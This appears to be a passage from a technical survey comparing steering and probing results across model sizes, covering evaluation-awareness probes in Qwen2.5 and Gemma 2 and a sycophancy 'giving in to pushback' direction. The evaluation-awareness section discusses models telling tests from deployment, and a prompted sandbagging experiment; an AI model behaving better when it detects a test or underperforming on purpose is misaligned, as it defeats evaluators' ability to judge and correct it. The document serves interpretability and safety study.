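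A related result on Qwen3 is also inconclusive. The LessWrong post measured how much more strongly a model represents a word when the prompt tells it to think about the word than when the prompt tells it not to. It found no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, but warns that each family has too few models to rule one out.

### Which fault creates the rise?

The default procedure differs from the corrected one in using raw units, a fixed operating point, and the probability of the target's first token as the score. Wu and colleagues state that correcting any one of these removes the rise, but their evidence supports this only for the scoring method.

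They tested all four combinations of raw or normalised units with a fixed or held-out operating point, scoring each by the difference between target and control words. None showed a significant trend. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62). This combination still has the two faults that the paper's conclusion blames for the rise, so those faults are not enough to produce a clear rise under the stricter scoring. The varying dose is also unlikely to be the cause on its own, because it goes up and down with model size, while the default curve only goes up.

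To show that correcting the units alone is enough, Wu and colleagues would have to normalise the units while keeping the first-token score and the fixed operating point. To show the same for the operating point, they would have to change only the operating point. Testing all three factors fully takes eight combinations, and none of these four uses the first-token score. Wu and colleagues report one of the missing four, the default procedure, separately, so three remain untested.

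The non-significant results are also weak evidence that the trend was removed. The interval for raw units and a fixed operating point only just includes zero. For normalised units with held-out selection, the slope was again +0.31, but the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05, about eight times as wide as in the main analysis. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by at most a factor of about 1.4, so something else must differ between the two analyses. With an interval that wide, the test could have missed a large trend.

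The safest reading is that the steady rise depends on the full default procedure, and that no single fault has been shown to cause it. Wu and colleagues point out that uncalibrated steering strengths could just as easily create a false decline, which is a concern for the Llama 2 refusal results.

### From 24B to 72B

Steering still worked in much larger models. Wu and colleagues tested five of them, using a smaller grid of two layers and three strengths:

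| Model | Mean effect | 95% interval | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | +5.5 | 4.5 to 6.4 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +22.9 | 18.5 to 27.1 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | 2.7 to 7.2 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.5 | 3.0 to 6.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +7.1 | 6.0 to 8.3 | 0.88 |

The two measures rank the models very differently. Gemma-2-27B has by far the largest effect but the second-lowest pass rate, while Mistral-Small-24B passes on nearly every concept, though its effect is a quarter as large. A family can therefore look more or less steerable depending on the measure.

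Wu and colleagues conclude only that steering doesn't vanish at these sizes, because the coarser grid could miss a model's best setting. This caution matters most for Qwen3-32B, which would otherwise be a sixth point in the Qwen3 series. Its steering effect is well under half that of the 14B model. Including that result as measured would change the slope from about +0.3 to about −0.7 per doubling. Running the full grid on the 32B model would show how much of the drop is due to the coarser grid.

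The large models also ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory, a technique called quantisation. Wu and colleagues tested whether this affected the results by running Qwen3-32B at 16 and 8 bits per number. The effect was +4.9 at 16 bits and +4.3 at 8 bits, with overlapping intervals, so 8-bit precision probably doesn't explain the low score. Their test didn't include 4-bit precision, which the study used for models of 70B and above that didn't fit on one graphics card at 8 bits.

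### A score that is not calibrated across models

*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) also found no steady ranking by size. Its method builds a refusal vector from selected clusters of activations instead of the overall average. The paper scores a vector by how many standard deviations it puts between harmful and harmless prompts, and reports the gain over an ordinary difference-of-means vector. The gain was 0.006 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.006 for Qwen2.5-14B. It was 0.018 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.001 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.750 for Gemma-2-9B.

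Guérand and Nguyen warn that the score is not calibrated across models, and that the Gemma result doesn't mean Gemma is a hundred times more steerable than Llama. The score measures how well a vector separates activations, so it is closer to a probe result than to a change in behaviour. It also can't exceed 2 when the two groups of prompts are equally large, and ordinary vectors already scored between 1.97 and 1.99 in all three Qwen2.5 models. Gemma's started at 0.50, which left far more room for improvement. The differences between the Qwen2.5 sizes are also smaller than the random variation in Llama-3.1-8B, where Guérand and Nguyen found a standard deviation of 0.002 across five random seeds.

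## Probes for evaluation awareness in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2

A probe for evaluation awareness works less well on Qwen2.5-7B than on the 3B model, and somewhat better on 14B than on 7B. In Gemma 2, the same kind of probe gets worse with each increase in model size, from 2B to 27B. The drop in Qwen2.5 is too large for the choice of test prompts to explain, but it may come from how the probe works rather than from what the models represent.

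Evaluation awareness here means information in a model's activations that distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts, which come from real users. It matters for safety because a model that detects a test could behave better during the test than afterwards.

### From yes-or-no questions to a probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed the method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 203 questions that ask the model whether it is undergoing an evaluation, each with the lettered answers yes and no. They ran each question once with each answer and recorded the activation at the answer token. At every layer, the probe direction u is the difference of means between the "test" and "deployment" answers, rescaled to length 1. To score a new prompt with T tokens, they projected the activation at each token onto u and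 took the average:

s = (1/T) × (h₁·u + h₂·u + … + h_T·u)

The test prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose relevant part has 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The probe did best at layer 23 of 80, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters scored 0.598, so a probe could reach an AUROC near 0.6 on these prompts without any information about testing.

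### A power law without Qwen

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to what they describe as 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far the best layer's AUROC lies from 0.5, and report that this distance follows a power law in model size. A power law has the form

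|AUROC − 0.5| = a × N^b

where N is the number of parameters. If b were 0.1, for example, a tenfold increase in size would multiply the distance by about 1.26. Chaudhary and colleagues draw a smoothed trend line but give no value for b and no margin of error. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so the curve would have to flatten eventually.

The paper leaves Qwen2.5 out of its main analysis because of what it calls anomalous patterns, which it links to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. In its appendix, the Qwen results don't rise with model size.

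This exclusion weakens the law considerably. Chaudhary and colleagues list ten models in the four remaining families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. The total of 15 may therefore include the Qwen models. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend within a family, and they describe its largest model, the 27B, as an outlier in the layer-by-layer results. Part of the overall rise could also come from differences between families, since the smallest model is a Gemma and the largest is a Llama.

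Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous, but this removed the clearest evidence against a law that is supposed to hold across model families. The remaining results support a narrower finding, that larger models tended to score higher in the families the researchers kept. The researchers did publish the Qwen results, however, so readers can judge the exclusion. They also extended a method tested on one model to models spanning a 250-fold range of sizes.

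### Six sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the analysis. Manek built the directions from 203 prompt pairs, scored them on all 400 SAD prompts, and recorded the highest AUROC across layers. Depth in the table is the best layer's position as a fraction of all layers. Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model itself labelled correctly when asked whether they came from evaluation or deployment.

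| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
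| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

The distance from 0.5 does not follow a rising power law in any family in the table. A power law fitted to the six Qwen2.5 models has an exponent of about −0.01, so the distance barely changes with size. In Gemma 2 the exponent is about −0.4, so the distance shrinks by about a quarter with each doubling in size. The distance also falls in Llama 3.2, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

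The two papers' results for Qwen are more alike than their titles suggest. Chaudhary and colleagues also found no rise with size and unusually late peaks in some Qwen models, and in both papers the best layer of Qwen2.5-32B is layer 2. The papers differ on whether those results should count.

### Is the drop at 7B larger than chance?

An AUROC from 400 prompts would change somewhat with a different 400. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for this uncertainty. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the standard error is

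SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. These simple expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions give similar errors.

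With A = 0.75 and 200 prompts of each kind, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The numerator is 0.1875 + 199 × 0.0375 + 199 × 0.0804, or about 23.6. Dividing by 40,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.024.

For the difference between two models, the simplest calculation treats their errors as independent and adds the squares:

| Step in Qwen2.5 | Change in AUROC | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
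|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | +0.080 | 0.034 | 2.3 |
| 1.5B to 3B | +0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0 |
| 3B to 7B | −0.102 | 0.035 | 2.9 |
| 7B to 14B | +0.064 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| 14B to 32B | −0.024 | 0.035 | 0.7 |

If the 3B and 7B models had the same AUROC, a difference this large would appear about 0.3% of the time. Correcting for the choice of the largest of five steps raises that to about 1.6%, so the drop is probably real for prompts of this kind. The change from 14B to 32B could easily be noise.

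Treating the errors as independent is conservative, because every model saw the same prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model to classify are probably hard for another, so part of the error cancels when two models are compared. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the difference between two AUCs as the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the drop from 3B to 7B would be about 4.1 standard errors and the recovery at 14B about 2.5, but the last step would still be only 1.0.

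In Gemma 2, the drop from 2B to 9B is 2.6 standard errors, and the drop from 9B to 27B is 1.9, again treating errors as independent. The total drop from 2B to 27B is 4.6 standard errors.

### What the standard error leaves out

This calculation covers only the choice of test prompts. Manek also picked the best layer using the same prompts used for the final score, which inflates every result. That probably matters little for the drop at 7B. The 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28, so the 3B model had slightly more chances of a high score by luck. Even if all layers were equally good and their errors independent, the difference in expected inflation would be only about 0.003.

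The choice of training prompts could matter more. All the directions come from one set of 203 artificial questions, and a different set would give different directions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a score can vary with direction. On 120 SAD prompts, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.814, while ten random directions at the same layer averaged 0.476 with a spread of ±0.102. That spread is about twice the error expected from sampling 120 prompts, if half belong to each class. A probe direction isn't random, so its score may vary much less. Rebuilding the probe from resampled training questions would measure this variation directly.

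The tokens also differ between training and testing. The direction comes from activations at a single answer token, but the score averages over all the tokens of an ordinary prompt. A direction that separates "yes, this is a test" from "no, it isn't" at the end of a question may not represent the same thing in the middle of a maths problem.

Manek's direction points from deployment answers towards evaluation answers, so test prompts should score higher. But Manek computed AUROC with deployment prompts as the positive class, so a value above 0.5 means that deployment prompts tend to score higher. Taken literally, the best probes therefore rank the prompts in the opposite order from the one expected. For this reason, Manek warns against interpreting the sign and treats AUROC only as a measure of how well the two kinds of prompt separate.

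A better-trained probe can also find far more information. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on held-out ones. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct it had an AUROC of 0.996, while a difference-of-means probe stayed near chance. The logistic probe may have used formatting or topic rather than anything about testing, but the model's activations clearly contained information that separates the two classes. A low score for Manek's probe therefore shows that one direction transfers poorly to these prompts, not that the model lacks the information.

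### Other prompts, other curves

Nayan and colleagues also ran the original difference-of-means method on many of the same models, using a subset of the SAD prompts. Their AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, 0.860 at 1B and 0.696 at 3B, closely match Manek's, and the best layers are in the same places. The decline in Gemma 2 did not reappear. AUROC rose from 0.687 at 2B to 0.707 at 9B in the instruction-tuned models, and from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base models. They did not test Qwen2.5 in this comparison, so the drop at 7B has not been checked in the same way.

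The shape of a size series can change even when the weights don't. Qwen3 models can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they write out reasoning before answering. Nayan and colleagues probed both modes:

| Qwen3 size | AUROC, non-thinking | AUROC, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.718 | 0.734 |
| 1.7B | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| 4B | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| 8B | 0.727 | 0.778 |
| 14B | 0.684 | 0.696 |

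Without thinking, the probe works best at 1.7B and declines at larger sizes, but with thinking it works best at 8B and almost worst at 1.7B. Switching modes changed a single model's AUROC by up to 0.05, half the drop in Qwen2.5. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template, the standard formatting around a conversation, than with two alternatives.

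The trend can also change with the benchmark. On SAD, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models rise from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, as Chaudhary and colleagues would predict. On a dataset that varies a prompt's format separately from its purpose, the same models score 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728, respectively. The steady rise on SAD may therefore reflect growing sensitivity to format.

That dataset comes from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), in which Devbunova trained a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When real users' requests appeared as multiple-choice or structured problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on examples that broke the link between format and purpose cut this to 7.2%. Devbunova's probes used logistic regression and different training data from Manek's, so the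 94.5% figure doesn't apply to Manek's probes. But a probe tested only on SAD could have the same problem if its test and deployment prompts differ in format.

Directions may also fail altogether to transfer between benchmarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used several contrastive directions to predict when a model would emit a marker of evaluation awareness. One direction reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark but fell below 0.5 on real user conversations.

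### The shift from late to early layers

Manek's main finding is that the best layer is late in smaller models and early in larger ones. In Qwen2.5, it is near the end at 1.5B and 3B, near the middle at 7B, and among the first layers at 14B and 32B. In Gemma 2, it is late at 2B and 9B and about a third of the way through at 27B. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is an exception, with its best layer about a third of the way through.

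Manek suggests that small models rely on surface cues that become separable only after much processing, while larger ones represent the context more abstractly and make it available earlier. The peak at 14B comes so early that this explanation is hard to accept. That model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 means layer 1. Manek counts layers from 1 and reads the residual stream before attention, so at layer 1 the stream contains only token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before combining any of them.

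If that count is right, the activation at the answer token depends only on whether the answer is A or B, and the probe direction would run from one letter to the other. An AUROC of 0.754 along it would mean that test and deployment prompts contain different words, and that those words happen to differ along this arbitrary direction. If the code instead counts from zero, the activation has passed through one layer, which is still little processing for forming an abstract representation of the whole prompt.

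The best layer is also unstable. Nayan and colleagues found that the best layer for Qwen3-14B was 33 without thinking and 6 with thinking, although the AUROCs were nearly equal. When two distant layers score almost the same, a small change in the prompts can change which one scores highest.

Their other models don't show a general shift towards early layers. The best layer moves from 22 in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 4 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. This shift is in the same direction as Manek's, but Manek found a late peak at 9B. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2 models, the best layer moves later with size, from 9 at 0.5B to 10 at 1.5B and 23 at 7B. It also moves later in the base versions of Gemma 3.

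Evidence from models' written explanations also weighs against Manek's account. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models of up to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models under 5B, but only about 60% from the largest models, whose explanations more often referred to known benchmarks or the purpose of the prompt. Recognising purpose should take more processing than recognising format. If the explanations reflect what happens inside the models, the signal should therefore not move to the first layers as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that written explanations don't always reflect a model's internal processing.

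### Could the models have seen the test?

Contamination means test material appeared in a model's training data. Chaudhary and colleagues cited it as a reason to exclude Qwen, but Manek pointed out that the evidence concerned mathematics benchmarks, not SAD. Manek therefore ran two checks on the SAD prompts.

For the completion check, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 prompts and compared its continuation with the missing part using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the same word sequence appears in both texts, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete match. All 11 models scored between 0.11 and 0.16. This is strong evidence against widespread word-for-word memorisation, although a sample of 50 prompts could miss a few memorised ones, and a model can recognise a text that it can't recite.

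The other check used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Manek divided the perplexity of 100 SAD prompts by that of 100 similar prompts from another part of the dataset. Familiarity with the tested prompts should push the ratio below 1, but it ranged from 1.2 to 2.1 across the Qwen2.5 models and from 3.1 to 6.3 across the Gemma 2 models.

This result is harder to interpret because the comparison prompts share some of their text with the tested ones, so a model could have seen both. Ratios as high as 6 also suggest that the two sets differ in difficulty, which could hide a modest effect of familiarity. In Qwen2.5 the ratio falls from 2.05 at 0.5B to 1.18 at 32B, with one reversal at 14B. Larger models may have retained more of the test text, or they may predict difficult text better. Neither check includes text the models are known to have memorised, so neither shows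 how large a positive result should be.

To explain the shape of the curve, contamination would also have to affect the probe differently at 3B and 7B, but neither check shows a sudden change between those sizes. Qwen2.5 does change in another way there, using tied embeddings up to 3B but not from 7B.

A model may have learned what benchmark questions look like without having seen these particular prompts, and Manek says the checks can't rule this out. But that kind of knowledge is arguably part of evaluation awareness. Singh and Chaudhary count recalling a known benchmark as one way a model can recognise a test. Excluding a family because its models have learned a lot about benchmarks could therefore remove some of the ability the study set out to measure.

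### Answers and steering do not follow the probe

In Qwen2.5, the models' answers follow a different pattern from the probe scores. The 1.5B and 3B models have the best probe scores in the family but do no better than guessing when asked directly. The 7B model has the worst probe score but answers 59% of prompts correctly. Across the six sizes, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy is about −0.7, although six models are too few to establish a negative relationship. In Gemma 2, AUROC and accuracy fall together.

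Manek measured these accuracies with only one wording of the question. Llama-3.2-1B also gave a usable answer to only 60% of prompts, so its accuracy covers a selected part of the data. Still, Nayan and colleagues found a similar disconnect with a different behavioural test. Across their models, probe scores had almost no correlation (−0.11) with how well the models distinguished test transcripts from real ones.

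Steering along these directions has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, then added the probe direction, which restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence saying that the model was now deployed restored 83%. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once and reduced its AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones from 0.676 to 0.552. A random vector changed the AUROC by 0.009. Steering three other models at a single layer changed their AUROC by at most 0.017.

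Singh and Chaudhary come closest to testing steering across a series of model sizes. They selected 200 prompts that elicited strong evaluation awareness and steered each model away from it at the four layers with the highest AUROC. After steering, Gemma-3-1B labelled 17.5% of the prompts as deployment, the 4B model 15.5% and the 12B model 39.0%. The dip at 4B is four prompts, well within chance, but the rise at 12B is more than five standard errors. However, they used the same steering strength of −0.6 in every model, so the larger effect at 12B may partly reflect stronger steering relative to the size of that model's activations.

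## The direction for giving in to pushback in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3

A direction for giving in to pushback is much easier to find in Qwen2.5-7B than in the 3B model, although the evaluation-awareness probe got worse between the same two sizes. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for this direction in eight instruction-tuned models, five from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters met their standard. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B made it abandon correct answers less often. The score drops at 14B, but by a small enough amount to be noise. The rise from 3B to 7B is unlikely to be due to chance, though part of it may come from the wording of the pushback.

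### From a changed answer to a direction

The study uses 568 trivia questions. A model answers, a scripted user objects, and the model answers again. The user expresses plain doubt, claims expert authority, gets upset, or says that other people disagree. Each kind of pushback has five wordings, and every model sees the same wording for a given question. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges which answer each reply finally commits to. A "flip" is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a "hold" is a correct answer that the model keeps.

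Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer. Simply comparing all flips with all holds could produce a direction that separates hard questions from easy ones. They therefore used only matched questions, meaning those that produced at least one flip and one hold in the same model. For each matched question q they computed

d_q = (mean activation before flips) − (mean activation before holds)

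and averaged d_q over the questions to get the direction d.

To score d, they left out one question, fitted d on the others, and projected the left-out question's activations onto it. They repeated this for every question and calculated one AUROC from the pooled scores. Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), shows why scoring on held-out questions matters. With 52 exchanges from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction had an AUROC of 0.814 on the data used to fit it and 0.53 on held-out questions. The activations had about 30 times as many dimensions as there were exchanges, so a direction could fit almost any labelling of its training data.

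The researchers also shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure after each shuffle to find the range of scores that meaningless labels produce. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded the shuffled average by two standard deviations. The researchers set both criteria before collecting data.

A positive control used the same method to separate prompts with pushback from prompts without it. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, so the method can find an obvious direction. But that task is very easy, so a perfect score doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle direction.

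| Model | Matched questions | Best layer | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 3 | 0.678 | 0.686 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 23 | 0.632 | 0.580 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 33 | 0.617 | 0.572 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 19 | 0.778 | 0.574 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 31 | 0.720 | 0.618 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 13 | 0.569 | 0.559 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 15 | 0.655 | 0.603 | no |
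| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 24 | 0.710 | 0.602 | yes |

The 0.5B result is based on only 17 questions and doesn't exceed its threshold, so it provides little evidence about the smallest model. The other seven do exceed theirs, and Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a weak signal is present in all of them. That is doubtful for Llama-3.2-1B, which exceeds its threshold by only 0.01. The threshold doesn't seem to account for picking the best of many layers.

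### Is the fall from 7B to 14B real?

Aamir and Bin Adil give no margins of error for the AUROCs, but the thresholds allow a rough estimate. Each threshold is the shuffled average plus two standard deviations. If the shuffled average is 0.5, then

standard deviation ≈ (threshold − 0.5) / 2

which is 0.037 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.059 for the 14B model. Treating these as the standard errors of the real scores, and the errors of different models as independent, gives the following:

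| Step | Change in AUROC | Estimated standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | −0.046 | 0.101 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | −0.015 | 0.054 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 7B | +0.161 | 0.052 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 14B | −0.058 | 0.070 | 0.8 |
| Llama, 1B to 3B | +0.086 | 0.059 | 1.4 |
| Llama, 3B to 8B | +0.055 | 0.072 | 0.8 |

The drop from 7B to 14B is well within noise. A difference as large as the one between 3B and 7B would appear by chance about 0.2% of the time, or about 0.7% after correcting for having picked the largest of four steps.

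The assumption about the average is reasonable. The earlier study published full figures for two models, and their shuffled averages were 0.504 and 0.487, with standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.047. The shortcut would have estimated those standard deviations at 0.037 and 0.041. But a standard deviation from only 20 shuffles is uncertain by about 16%, and shuffling keeps the same questions, so it misses the variation that a different set of questions would add. If the true errors were 50% larger, the jump would still be 2.1 standard errors, and the fall only 0.6.

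Aamir and Bin Adil suggest another reason for the lower score at 14B. This model gives in least often, on 15.1% of initially correct answers, which leaves fewer flips to learn from. A direction fitted on fewer examples is less accurate, so its expected score falls even if the model represents the behaviour equally well. Refitting the 7B direction on random sets of 61 questions would show how much the number of examples affects the score. It can't explain the jump from 3B to 7B, because those two models had similar numbers of matched questions.

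These errors also make the 0.70 bar an unreliable way to separate the models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B passed by less than half a standard error, and either could fail with another set of questions. Only Qwen2.5-7B passed comfortably. The three Llama scores rise with size, but three points are weak evidence of a trend.

### Giving in, or the kind of pushback?

Each question received each kind of pushback once, so when a model flipped on a question in one exchange and held in another, the two exchanges contained different kinds of pushback. If plain doubt causes more flips than an emotional appeal, a direction that only detects plain doubt will predict flips. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the kind of pushback and flipping, so comparing against the shuffled scores can't rule this problem out.

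Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of it when they tested individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Heads in the first layer have barely begun to combine information, so their outputs should not predict whether the model will give in. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of them exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% of heads in the middle third of the network.

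The published counts suggest that the same problem affects the comparison across sizes. Among questions where exactly one of plain doubt and emotional appeal caused a flip, plain doubt caused 35 of 63 flips (56%) in Qwen2.5-3B, so knowing the kind of pushback barely helps to predict a flip. Plain doubt caused 49 of 64 (77%) in the 7B model and 33 of 43 (77%) in the 14B model. In the two larger Llama models, emotional appeal caused more of these flips, 64% at 3B and 70% at 8B. Models with a more lopsided split also tend to have a higher AUROC. The rank correlation is 0.86 across seven models, leaving out the underpowered 0.5B model, and 0.64 when that model is included.

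Part of the jump from 3B to 7B may thus reflect a growing difference between the effects of two kinds of pushback. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has an AUROC of only 0.632 despite a 71% split. Aamir and Bin Adil also fitted a separate direction within each kind of pushback. Within each model, these directions all had positive cosine similarity, but it was as low as 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A more direct test would be to subtract the average activation for each kind of pushback before fitting the direction.

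### Three ablations

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated each direction that had a passing score, as well as the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control. They compared flip rates with and without the ablation on questions that they had not used to find the direction and that the model initially answered correctly in both conditions.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before | Change, percentage points | 95% interval |
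|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. The model also withdrew slightly fewer answers without replacing them (1.5%, down from 2.0%), so it was mostly keeping its correct answers. The other two models showed no detectable effect. Qwen2.5-14B also qualified for an ablation, but the researchers postponed it because of a spending limit they had set in advance.

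The paper concludes that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but three ablations are weak evidence for this. The model with the best probe also had the largest effect, which would happen one time in three by chance. The other two models don't fit the pattern, since the estimated reduction was larger in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the better probe.

The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is also inconclusive rather than null, because its interval includes −4.8. The two Qwen effects differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error. Llama-3.1-8B differs clearly from Qwen2.5-7B, by about 2.5 standard errors, but the models come from different families, so the data can't separate the effect of a better probe from the other differences between Qwen and Llama.

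The negative control also has a gap. Ablating a weak direction in the 1.5B model has no detectable effect, but ablating an arbitrary direction in the 7B model might have one. Testing random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would show whether it does.

### Do better probes go with larger effects elsewhere?

A wider comparison gives the idea some support. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. They built a direction from cases where the model followed the cue and cases where it resisted, then subtracted it at every layer. "Recovered" in the table is the share of lost correct answers that the subtraction restored.

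| Model | Mean AUROC | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 20.1% |

The rank correlation is 0.8, and five models in random order would score at least that high about 7% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B again combines a strong probe with a strong effect, and Llama-3.1-8B again responds weakly. But the results show no threshold at 0.70, since Mistral-7B falls just below it and still recovers about nine times as many answers as it does with a random direction.

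Llama-3.1-8B is also more steerable in other tests than its null ablation result suggests. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that varying the strength of a steering vector changed the model's rate of factual sycophancy by 22%. The steering pushed the model both towards and away from sycophancy, whereas ablation only removes what is already there.

A very accurate probe can also fail as a steering direction. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, 2026) trained a probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along its direction left the flip rate at 41.2%, compared with 40.7% without steering. Steering selected attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4%, and in Llama-3.2-3B the same approach lowered it from 51.7% to 25.0%. The probe's training examples seem to include the model's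 reply to the pushback, so it may partly detect an apology that the model has already written. Its accuracy isn't comparable with an AUROC measured before the reply begins.

Using attention heads did not help with the small models in Aamir and Bin Adil's study. The heads predicted flips best in the same models where the residual stream did, with a top AUROC of 0.840 in Qwen2.5-7B. Other interventions do work on small models. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël could control sycophancy in ten of eleven models from 1B to 14B by changing a single weight matrix in each. Noël measured deference to a user's opinion in a forced choice, which may be easier to change than a free answer after pushback. Even so, the absence of a usable direction below 7B doesn't mean that smaller models are hard to steer away from sycophancy.

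### A smooth trend in behaviour

The models' behaviour changes more regularly with size than the probe scores do. Aamir and Bin Adil compared the flip rate with the recovery rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that became correct after pushback.

| Model | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
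| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
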